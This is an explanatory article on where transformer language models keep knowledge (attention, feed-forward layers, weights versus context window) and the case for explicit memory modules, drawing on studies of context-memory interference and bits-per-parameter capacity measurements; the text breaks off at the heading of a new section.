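# How transformer language models store knowledge, and the case for explicit memory modules

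## Where a transformer language model keeps information

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, and it writes by adding one piece at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation.

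A transformer language model holds information in two built-in places. One is the context window, the text it can process at once, whose contents are lost when the session ends. The other is its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed after the model is released. Developers often add a third place outside the model, using documents, databases or notes. Some researchers consider the built-in two-part design faulty and want to add an explicit memory module, a further store inside the network itself.

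### One question, step by step

Take the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a name like Curie may well come out in two pieces). A table of learned vectors, the embeddings, then supplies a list of numbers for each token: 512 numbers in the original transformer, several thousand in many current ones. From here on the model works only with these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two corrections to every vector:

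new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each vector it computes three others, by multiplying with three weight matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it takes in. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

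Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from getting too large when keys have many entries. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. So the vector at "born" can take in information from "Marie Curie", and the vector at the question mark can take in information from both. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer.

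A model that generates text lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Later tokens therefore cannot change an earlier token's keys and values, so the software computes them once and saves them. The saved vectors make up the key-value cache, which is the physical form of the context window and grows with every token. Engineers have worked hard to shrink it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with a one-million-token window, the part of the cache that spans the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than in the company's first model. For a full window, that part needs just under a gigabyte, compared with nearly 400 gigabytes at the first model's rate.

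Systems usually discard the cache when a session ends. DeepSeek's system keeps some of it on disk to avoid processing the same opening text twice. This doesn't turn the text into knowledge, because the saved vectors help only when a new input begins with exactly the same passage.

The feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, which typically makes it four times longer, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a competent model will favour a token that leads to the answer "Warsaw". The question doesn't contain that word, so it has to come from the weights. Facts that a model can state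 without help from the context window are its parametric knowledge.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most research on where in the weights such facts sit has pointed at the feed-forward layers. Part of the reason is their form. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

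Here x is the incoming vector, K the first weight matrix, V the second, and f the step that removes negative numbers. Row by row, it comes to this:

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each row kᵢ of the first matrix acts as a key, and the product x · kᵢ measures how well the incoming vector x matches it. The output is a sum of the value rows vᵢ, weighted by those matches. This is almost the attention formula, except that there is no softmax, so the weights need not add up to one. A bigger difference is that attention computes its keys and values from the current text, while those in the feed-forward layer are learned in training and are the same for every text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the transformer's inventors had already pointed out the resemblance.

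Geva and colleagues then looked at what the keys respond to. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer, drew 160 keys at random, and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more about subject matter, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value ranked highest was the actual next token of its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer. These results concern patterns in text and don't show that the model stores individual facts, such as a person's birthplace.

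Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, trace roughly how a model recalls a fact. They ran two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked parts of the computation to see when the right answer became less likely. Applied to the Curie question, their account is roughly that the feed-forward parts of the early layers add information associated with Curie, such as physics, radium and Poland, to the vector at the last piece of her name. Meanwhile, the final position takes in the relation, here birthplace. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the Curie vector. The researchers observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. They also found that the heads often had pairs of subjects and attributes in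 their own weights, which means that even on this account attention stores some of the facts.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes studies that probe or edit models as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single key-value pairs tied to one person. When they reversed the sign of one such unit in the model Qwen2.5-7B and tripled its strength, the model's recall score for facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found the same kind of selective loss for 131 of 200 people and places, but the effect was weaker in the six other models they tried.

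Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked instead which layers a name has to pass through before the model can answer. For most facts, the name had to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, and a second set of layers could usually do the same job. The two results may be compatible if a single unit identifies the person and later layers fill in the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers in small Qwen models. One of their three tests did not show this, which they attributed to a weakness in the test. Their finding is harder to interpret, since the Qwen family also shows the clearest single-unit effects. Feed-forward layers seem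 to hold many of the facts in many models, but nobody can yet show that a fact such as Curie's birthplace is stored in only one place in the weights.

The feed-forward layers also hold most of the weights. If d is the length of a token's vector, the attention part of a standard layer has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights, and the feed-forward part has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d². The feed-forward layers therefore hold two-thirds of the weights, excluding embeddings. The share is much higher in many recent models because they use a mixture of experts, which replaces one feed-forward block with many and passes each token through only a few, so that the model can grow without more computation per token. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, feed-forward weights make up 114.7 billion of 116.8 billion parameters, about 98%, and attention weights make up less than 1% (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b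 Model Card*, 2025).

"Attention-only" is therefore a loose description of an ordinary transformer. The 2017 paper puts a feed-forward network in every layer. Its abstract calls the design "based solely on attention mechanisms" in contrast to recurrent and convolutional networks, the older ways of handling sequences.

### Three stores compared

Suppose a user types a fact that wasn't in the model's training text, such as that a colleague called Ana comes from Porto. The model can answer questions about Ana immediately, but it can't in the next session. If the fact had appeared often enough in training, it might be stored in the weights and available in every session. A program could also save the sentence in a file and paste it back into the context window whenever Ana comes up.

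| | Context window | Weights | Store outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How information gets in | The model processes the text once | Training, through a great many small adjustments | A program saves a file or a database record |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends | Until someone trains the model again | Until someone deletes it |
| Size | Up to a million tokens or so | Billions to trillions of numbers | Whatever the disks can hold |
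| Cost of a read | Rises with the amount of text in the window | The same for every token, however much the weights hold | A search, and usually room in the context window for what it finds |

Plain attention compares every token with every earlier one, so processing twice the text takes about four times the computation. Newer models avoid much of this computation by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

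Information stored in a model's weights takes much more computation to write than to read. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, whether or not that token requires recalling a fact. DeepSeek set those parameters by training the model on 33 trillion tokens.

Because the weights stay fixed after training, every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Developers can add later knowledge without retraining from scratch by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen body of text. They routinely use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves, but using it to add knowledge can make the model lose earlier knowledge or skills, because the weights that change to fit the new text also serve older knowledge. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

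### Memory with an address

An explicit memory module is a distinct store that a model reads by lookup. Developers can enlarge or change it separately from the rest of the network, called the backbone. Each addressable entry, usually a learned vector, is called a memory slot. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), classifies a store as explicit memory only if it has its own controllable way of being read and written. The key-value cache does not meet this criterion. It is stored as a table, but the architecture dictates how the model uses it, and it has no separate controls for finding or changing an entry. The survey also distinguishes memory that changes only during training from memory that can change while the model is in use.

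The meaning of "explicit memory" varies between papers. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the term for stores outside the model, such as text collections and databases. Zhoubian and colleagues count mixtures of experts as explicit memory, although most people who build them think of them as a way to save computation.

An ordinary feed-forward layer has keys and values but doesn't meet the definition, because its input is a vector that attention has already mixed with the surrounding text, so there is no fixed list of inputs to serve as addresses. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained feed-forward layers directly on the token embeddings, without any input from attention. The output then depends only on the token, so they could compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary, keep the results in a table and fetch entries from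 storage when needed. The model performed worse as a result, and they added an intermediate design to recover some of the lost performance.

Researchers proposed separate memories for neural networks before the transformer existed. In *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that learns to make rapid changes to a second network's weights, which then serve as short-term storage. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) connected this scheme to a simplified form of attention. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network a matrix of memory rows M(i). To read, the network computes a share w(i) for each row and sums all w(i)M(i), much as attention does with its values. To write, it partly erases the rows in proportion to their shares and then adds new content. Every step is smooth, so ordinary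 training can teach the network to use the matrix, and it learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) joined a long-term memory to components that learn to reason with it. A successor, *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015), filled such a memory with facts from the database Freebase, trained a network to answer questions from it, and then added facts from a second source, Reverb, without retraining the network.

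## The argument that transformers confuse working context with stored knowledge

The memory networks of 2014 and 2015 kept their facts in a store apart from the network that reasoned about them. A standard transformer has no such division: by the upper layers, each vector combines information from the current text with information from the weights. Critics say that this design confuses the two. Their complaint usually runs together four claims:

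- Transformers have no operation for looking up a fact, so they have to compute their way to it.
- Nothing a model reads in use ever reaches its weights.
- Recalled facts and current text interfere with each other.
- A system that keeps learning needs a fast store as well as a slow one.

These claims can be true or false independently, and they call for different remedies. For example, a faster way to look up facts wouldn't help a model keep new ones, and a model that stored everything it read in its weights might still mix up its sources.

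### No lookup

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that transformers have to "simulate retrieval through computation". They divide the work of predicting text into reasoning and reproducing names and stock phrases, which stay much the same wherever they occur. N-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, handle such phrases well with little computation. The researchers take this as a sign that a lookup table would be enough for these phrases. A transformer has no such table, so it needs several early layers of attention and feed-forward computation to recognise that a run of tokens is a particular person's name. Its number of layers is limited, and those it uses to recognise a name aren't available for harder work. The researchers conclude that transformers should have a lookup table, and they built one, called Engram, for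 short word sequences.

Feed-forward layers, with their learned keys and values, are already a form of lookup, but the argument still holds as a claim about how much computation lookup takes. A standard layer has to compare the incoming vector with every one of its keys, and the earlier layers must first produce a vector that matches the right ones. Engram computes an address from the tokens themselves and reads the entry stored there, so a bigger table needs no more arithmetic per token.

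Attention can also do the feed-forward layer's job. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar and colleagues took out the feed-forward layers and gave attention some extra keys and values, which training sets and which are the same for every text. For a text of T tokens and N of these persistent vectors, the lists become

K = [k₁, …, k_T, m₁, …, m_N]
V = [v₁, …, v_T, u₁, …, u_N]

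where the k's and v's come from the text and the m's and u's are learned. The attention formula stays as it was. *DFSMN-SAN with Persistent Memory Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) took up the same layer for speech recognition. Since the softmax weights add up to one, a token that draws more on the text must draw less on the learned vectors. It is hard to think of a more thorough way to mix context with stored knowledge, and yet this one layer can replace both of the usual ones. So the boundary between attention and feed-forward layers doesn't seem to be essential, and a network can treat what it has read and what it has learned as entries in one list. The result doesn't answer the complaint about cost, because the model still compares each query with all the learned keys.

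There is also some evidence that a plain table would lose something. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length run out from one central node. The models saw every pair of neighbouring nodes and the full paths to some of the end nodes. The researchers then named an end node whose full path the model had never seen and asked for the route from the centre. The first step is the hardest, because choosing the right branch requires tracing the whole path back from the end node. With a table of neighbours, this takes a chain of lookups, which the researchers argue a model should find nearly impossible to learn without help at each step. Their models still learned the task, even on very large graphs, whereas models in earlier work that were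 given the graph in the context window had failed on small ones.

Their explanation is that training arranges the nodes' vectors so that the similarity of two vectors reflects how many steps separate the nodes. In a plain table, the score for a pair u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary and the matrix W records which pairs occurred together. In the geometric form, the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), which carries information even about pairs that never occurred together. The researchers suspect that retrieval from the geometric form is approximate, that single facts may be harder to edit, and that the model may produce associations that don't exist. The evidence so far comes from symbolic puzzles, and facts about people and places may behave differently.

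### No path from context to weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. The paper argues that a model's knowledge is either in the context window or in feed-forward layers that stopped changing when training ended. Nothing in the context window alters those layers, so a model keeps new knowledge only while the text containing it stays in the window.

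They also compare how often each part of the model changes. Attention's keys and values change with every token, which gives them an update frequency of infinity, while the feed-forward weights never change in use and have a frequency of zero. The brain works at many speeds in between. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), adds that the brain consolidates a new memory in two stages, stabilising it soon after learning, while the person is awake, and later replaying and reorganising it during sleep. A standard transformer does neither, and the group has proposed designs for both stages.

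This is correct as a description of a released model in ordinary use, but what follows from it is less clear. The weights stay fixed because developers leave them fixed. Attention and feed-forward layers don't prevent a company from training its model further after each conversation, though it might not want to, since a model that learned from every user could repeat one user's details to another. *Language Models Need Sleep* objects to the existing ways of doing this because full retraining costs too much to repeat often and repeated fine-tuning tends to cause catastrophic forgetting. That is a serious problem, but it's at least as much a problem with training methods as with the architecture.

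The comparison with amnesia is also loose. A context window of a million tokens can hold several long novels, much more than an amnesia patient can keep in mind, and a program can save notes and paste them back into the context later. Only experiments can show whether those notes are good enough.

### Interference between recalled facts and current text

If recalled facts and current text end up in the same vectors, each might corrupt the other. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) describes the two as competing pulls on the model's internal state. When they disagree, the stronger may win, or the model may produce an answer that neither source supports. This claim has by far the most experimental evidence.

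Words in a prompt can change a model's answer even when they shouldn't matter. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but when the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", it answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues give this example in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (NeurIPS 2024). They tested the effect on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 prompts that each come with a true and a false answer, such as Paris and Guam, and counted how often a model gave the false answer the higher probability. Starting the prompt with "Do not think of Guam" raised that share markedly in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, and repeating the sentence up to five times raised it further. True statements, such as that a person does not speak a certain language, had the same effect on the four types of fact they tried.

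Copying explains only part of this, because a related word such as "France" was enough to push models towards "French". The effect also worked in reverse, as "Do not think of Paris" made the correct answer more likely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that words in the prompt cue associated facts, more or less regardless of what the sentence means. The models were small, and the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions already handled "not" to some extent.

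Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found an even simpler effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models: any word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, even a random one, became more likely as the answer. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probabilities rose by a factor of 10 to 100. They usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a hundredfold increase would usually leave the wrong word at no more than about 10%. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The researchers traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, and when they switched those heads off, the models answered much as if the distracting text weren't there. This suggests that removing at least this kind of interference doesn't require a new architecture.

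Context can also suppress knowledge that the model needs. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test called EchoQA from facts that each model had already shown it knew. In one part, each question required combining a known fact with a new one. For example, the model was told that Z-man was born on Earth and asked for the shape of the planet he was born on. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option. On biology questions about invented species, Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no context and 63% of the time when the context supplied the new fact. When the context contained both facts, it chose "unknown" less than 0.1% of the time. The model could evidently combine the facts, but it often failed to recall the one it already knew when the context supplied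 only the other.

The 24% figure calls for caution because the models often guessed from the species' names when they had no context. OpenAI's o1 moved in the opposite direction, from 66% without context to 46% with it. Llama returned to 24% when told to rely on its own knowledge, which suggests that the knowledge was available all along.

Most other studies give models a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, and the results appear to conflict. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre's group swapped names in existing text, which made it internally inconsistent, while Xie's group used fluent passages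 written for the purpose.

He then tested five commercial and open models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film. With one false sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered the question and then saw the false sentence, they switched to the false answer 85.1% and 84.0% of the time. The false sentence misled models less often about well-known facts than obscure ones. In the second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer for 85% of the least-known subjects and 54% of the best-known.

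Giving the false answer here isn't necessarily a failure. Someone who states who directed a film and then asks who directed it may well want that answer back, and developers generally want models to trust the documents they supply. But even when the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, which is harder to excuse.

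The clearest sign that something other than sensible trust is at work comes from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 open models 47,299 prompts that each name a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask what the country's capital is. They also varied the wording and the surrounding text:

- A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in the model Pythia-2.8B. In a small Ministral model, the same kind of paragraph lowered it by 39 percentage points.
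- Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital in the original format. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), it did so 95% of the time.
- Changing "is London" to "is not London" hardly affected the smallest Pythia model, but it cut false answers by 42 points in the largest.

That last result suggests that the failure with "not" shrinks as models grow. Sensitivity to wording doesn't shrink with size, and within the Pythia family it was greatest in the largest model. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no stable preference for one source over the other. However, they tested models only up to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first.

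Stored facts can also keep a model from using the text in its context window. Liang and colleagues invented 1,600 entities, gave each a five-digit code, and taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B by training small sets of added weights in chosen parts of the network. When they used a single sentence pattern, the model could recall a code only in that pattern. With 53 patterns, and the added weights in the feed-forward layers, it recalled the codes perfectly however they phrased the question, but its accuracy at reading a code from the context window fell to 0%. With the added weights in the part of attention that computes queries and keys, accuracy was 95% at reading and 12% at recall.

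When the context gave one code and the weights another, the model trained on many patterns often produced neither. Its first digit matched the stored code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit the match was close to chance. Its confidence stayed the same throughout, which makes this kind of error hard to catch from the outside. The experiment is extreme, however, because the added training contained no examples of reading a code from context. Ordinary training includes many texts where the answer appears a few lines earlier, which may keep recall and reading from context in better balance. *PRISM* (2026) also describes failures in which strong stored facts override evidence in the prompt, and others in which misleading text overrides stored knowledge.

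These experiments show that interference is real, but not that a separate memory would fix it, because whatever a model reads from that memory must still enter the same vectors before it can affect the answer. *TASK Memory* (2026), which deals with assistants that save notes, similarly says that conflicts between the notes and the weights "cannot be fixed by better storage alone". Its method leaves the notes unchanged and steers the model, question by question, towards using a note or holding back. Engram has a gate for a related purpose. The vector at the current position, which already includes information from the surrounding text, determines how much of a retrieved entry gets through.

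Engram is designed to let context and stored knowledge interact. This makes sense because recall already depends on context, since the question itself has to bring up the right fact. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words like "love" and "football". When Niu and colleagues added a sentence before the prompt saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model favoured "Spanish" instead. The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it showed that the answer should be the name of a language. A model that kept text and stored knowledge strictly apart couldn't use a hint like this, and it couldn't work out the shape of Z-man's planet either. Letting the two interact in this way may make some interference unavoidable.

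### Two learning speeds

The last claim comes from neuroscience. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. To explain this, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reactivates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In their account, each reactivation changes the neocortex a little, and these changes accumulate to form the long-term memory.

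McClelland and colleagues used artificial neural networks to explain why the brain doesn't store everything in the neocortex straight away. Such networks can discover the structure that many examples share, but only if they learn each item gradually and in alternation with others. A fast store lets the system learn something new at once without disturbing that structure, and replay mixes the new item in with the old. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) later restated the theory and credited the neuroscientist David Marr with some of the ideas behind it. Applied to language models, the argument is that weights that serve everything the model knows must change slowly, so new facts need a second, faster store and some process of consolidation.

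An analogy with the brain isn't evidence about transformers, because artificial systems can work differently from biological ones. The theory isn't universally accepted even for brains. But the 1995 argument also claims that artificial networks need slow, mixed training, which researchers can test directly on transformers. It predicts catastrophic forgetting when networks are trained without this.

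It is less clear what kind of memory the theory supports. A transformer already has a fast store in its context window and a slow one in its weights, so one could read the theory as showing only that transformers need a way to move information between the two. The comparison with the brain doesn't imply a separate module either. *Nested Learning* draws on more recent neuroscience to argue that memory is spread across the brain, and recommends layers that update at a range of speeds.

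### What would count for or against each claim

An ordinary released model has, by definition, no path from its working context to its weights. This is the only claim in the argument that is true by definition, so what remains to be tested is whether the missing path matters in practice.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | A model with a lookup table outperforms an ordinary one with the same number of parameters and the same training computation, and its early layers do less work on names and phrases | The advantage disappears in larger or longer-trained models, or the table makes it harder to connect facts that never appeared together |
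| No path from context to weights | Models that update their weights in use retain and apply new facts better than models with saved notes, without losing old knowledge | Saved notes, or routine retraining, work just as well |
| Interference | Keeping the sources apart makes answers less sensitive to irrelevant text, and questions that need both sources don't suffer | Better training, or switching off a few attention heads, does the same in an unchanged transformer |
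| Two learning speeds | Quick changes to shared weights keep damaging old knowledge, while a fast store with replay avoids the damage | Ordinary weights can take in new facts quickly, one at a time, with little forgetting |

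## Synthetic biographies: how many facts the weights hold

Advocates of a separate memory often assume that ordinary weights store facts poorly. This is hard to test with real text. Nobody knows how many facts Wikipedia contains or how often a web crawl repeats each one, and a model may answer a question correctly only because it saw the same question in training. Researchers therefore use biographies of invented people, so that they know every fact and how often a model has read it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives another reason, which is that no fact about an invented person follows from another, so a correct answer has to come from memory rather than reasoning.

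### Counting a biography in bits

In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people. A program randomly assigned each person a name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then generated a six-sentence biography with sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." Each sentence has about 50 templates and the sentences can appear in any order, so each person has about 11 trillion possible biographies. A model can therefore train on 1,000 biographies of the same person with almost no repeated text.

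Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a field with more options holds more information:

| Field | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 months × 28 days × 200 years = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Working city | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

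The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use. For a population of N people, this takes about log₂(160,000,000 / N) bits per person, which is 10.6 bits for 100,000 people and 4 bits for 10 million. A whole biography therefore takes about 58 bits in the smaller population and 52 in the larger.

Models seldom recall everything perfectly, so the measure gives partial credit. The number of bits stored per parameter is

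R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here P is the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses p₁ and p₂ fall as the model gives higher probability to the correct names and attributes, respectively. If it predicts every attribute with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person adds the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses uniformly among the combinations, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes add nothing. Stock wording like "spent her early years in" adds nothing in either case.

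### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, on biographies alone. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with slightly more capacity than the facts required recalled nearly all of them. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

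With 1,000 exposures, the architecture made almost no difference. GPT-2 and two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, all came close to 2 bits, and so did a GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers. Attention can evidently store facts too, which is consistent with the 2019 experiment that merged the two kinds of layer. At 100 exposures, however, removing GPT-2's feed-forward layers reduced its capacity by more than a third, and LLaMA and Mistral stored about a quarter less than the standard GPT-2.

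The researchers traced that second loss to gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of intermediate values and take longer to train. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), recovers about half of the loss with Canon layers, small additions that mix each token with its near neighbours. So the feed-forward layer may affect how quickly a model learns facts more than how many it can eventually hold.

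A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per total parameter fell by a factor of just 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100. This weakens the argument that transformers need a lookup table to store more without computing more, because a mixture of experts already does much of that.

Training used 16-bit numbers, and rounding these to 8 bits afterwards barely reduced the models' capacity. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though a method that accounts for the rounding during training might do better. An 8-bit number can hold at most 8 bits, so the models were using a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

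### Why another measurement gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using random text. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the strings. As they added strings, the saving grew until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached this ceiling at 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

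The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count any information that helps predict any token, and their model only has to continue strings it has seen before, using the preceding tokens. The biography figure counts only names and attributes, although the model must also learn the surrounding sentences and connect each attribute to a person across varied wordings.

Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 exposures. They measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on all their larger datasets. They also found that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with the length of its vectors. The two findings are compatible because every entity in their data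 had its own token, so the embedding table grew along with the facts. At 49,920 facts, the table held 99% of the parameters.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for a random mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 for random labels. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is probably best read as specific to short facts about named things.

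### What a model with 7 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the attributes of nearly 300 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Their estimate depends on a guess about how much knowledge a word of real text contains. They put the encyclopedia and the textbooks at 20.5 billion words and believe that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.7 bits per word. Their own sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, which is nearly 0.9 bits per word. At that density, the two sources would hold 18 billion bits, too many for the model. Real text is very repetitive, so the lower figure may well be right, but the margin is small. If each fact appeared only 100 times, the model's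 capacity would be nearer 7 billion bits.

Real models also train on text that contains hardly anything worth learning. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk: biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The model was still trained on each useful biography 100 times, but it stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. Even 1,000 exposures did not quite match 100 exposures without junk. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org, placed at the start of a page, could serve the same purpose.

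Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web text and found a more abrupt change as the share of biographies rose. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after reading each about 3,000 times. Above about 30%, its accuracy began to climb. In principle, the model had enough room for all 320,000 biographies, which came to less than 20 million bits if the fields were as large as in the earlier experiments.

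They explain this as a problem of packing a knapsack. Suppose that the model's loss on web text falls with its capacity M according to

F(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

One more bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA / M^(α+1). One more bit spent on a fact lowers it by roughly f, the frequency with which that fact comes up. So training favours the fact only if

f > αA / M^(α+1)

Below this threshold the model does better overall by learning more about ordinary text, however long it trains. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 for M, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size would lower the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.

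Removing facts from the training data can therefore increase the number a model learns, as Gu and colleagues confirmed. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When they dropped nearly half of the people, so that each of the others came up more often, the model recalled about 40% of the full set. When they dropped only three-eighths, accuracy was again nearly zero. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key facts to the training text increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

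### Memorized but out of reach

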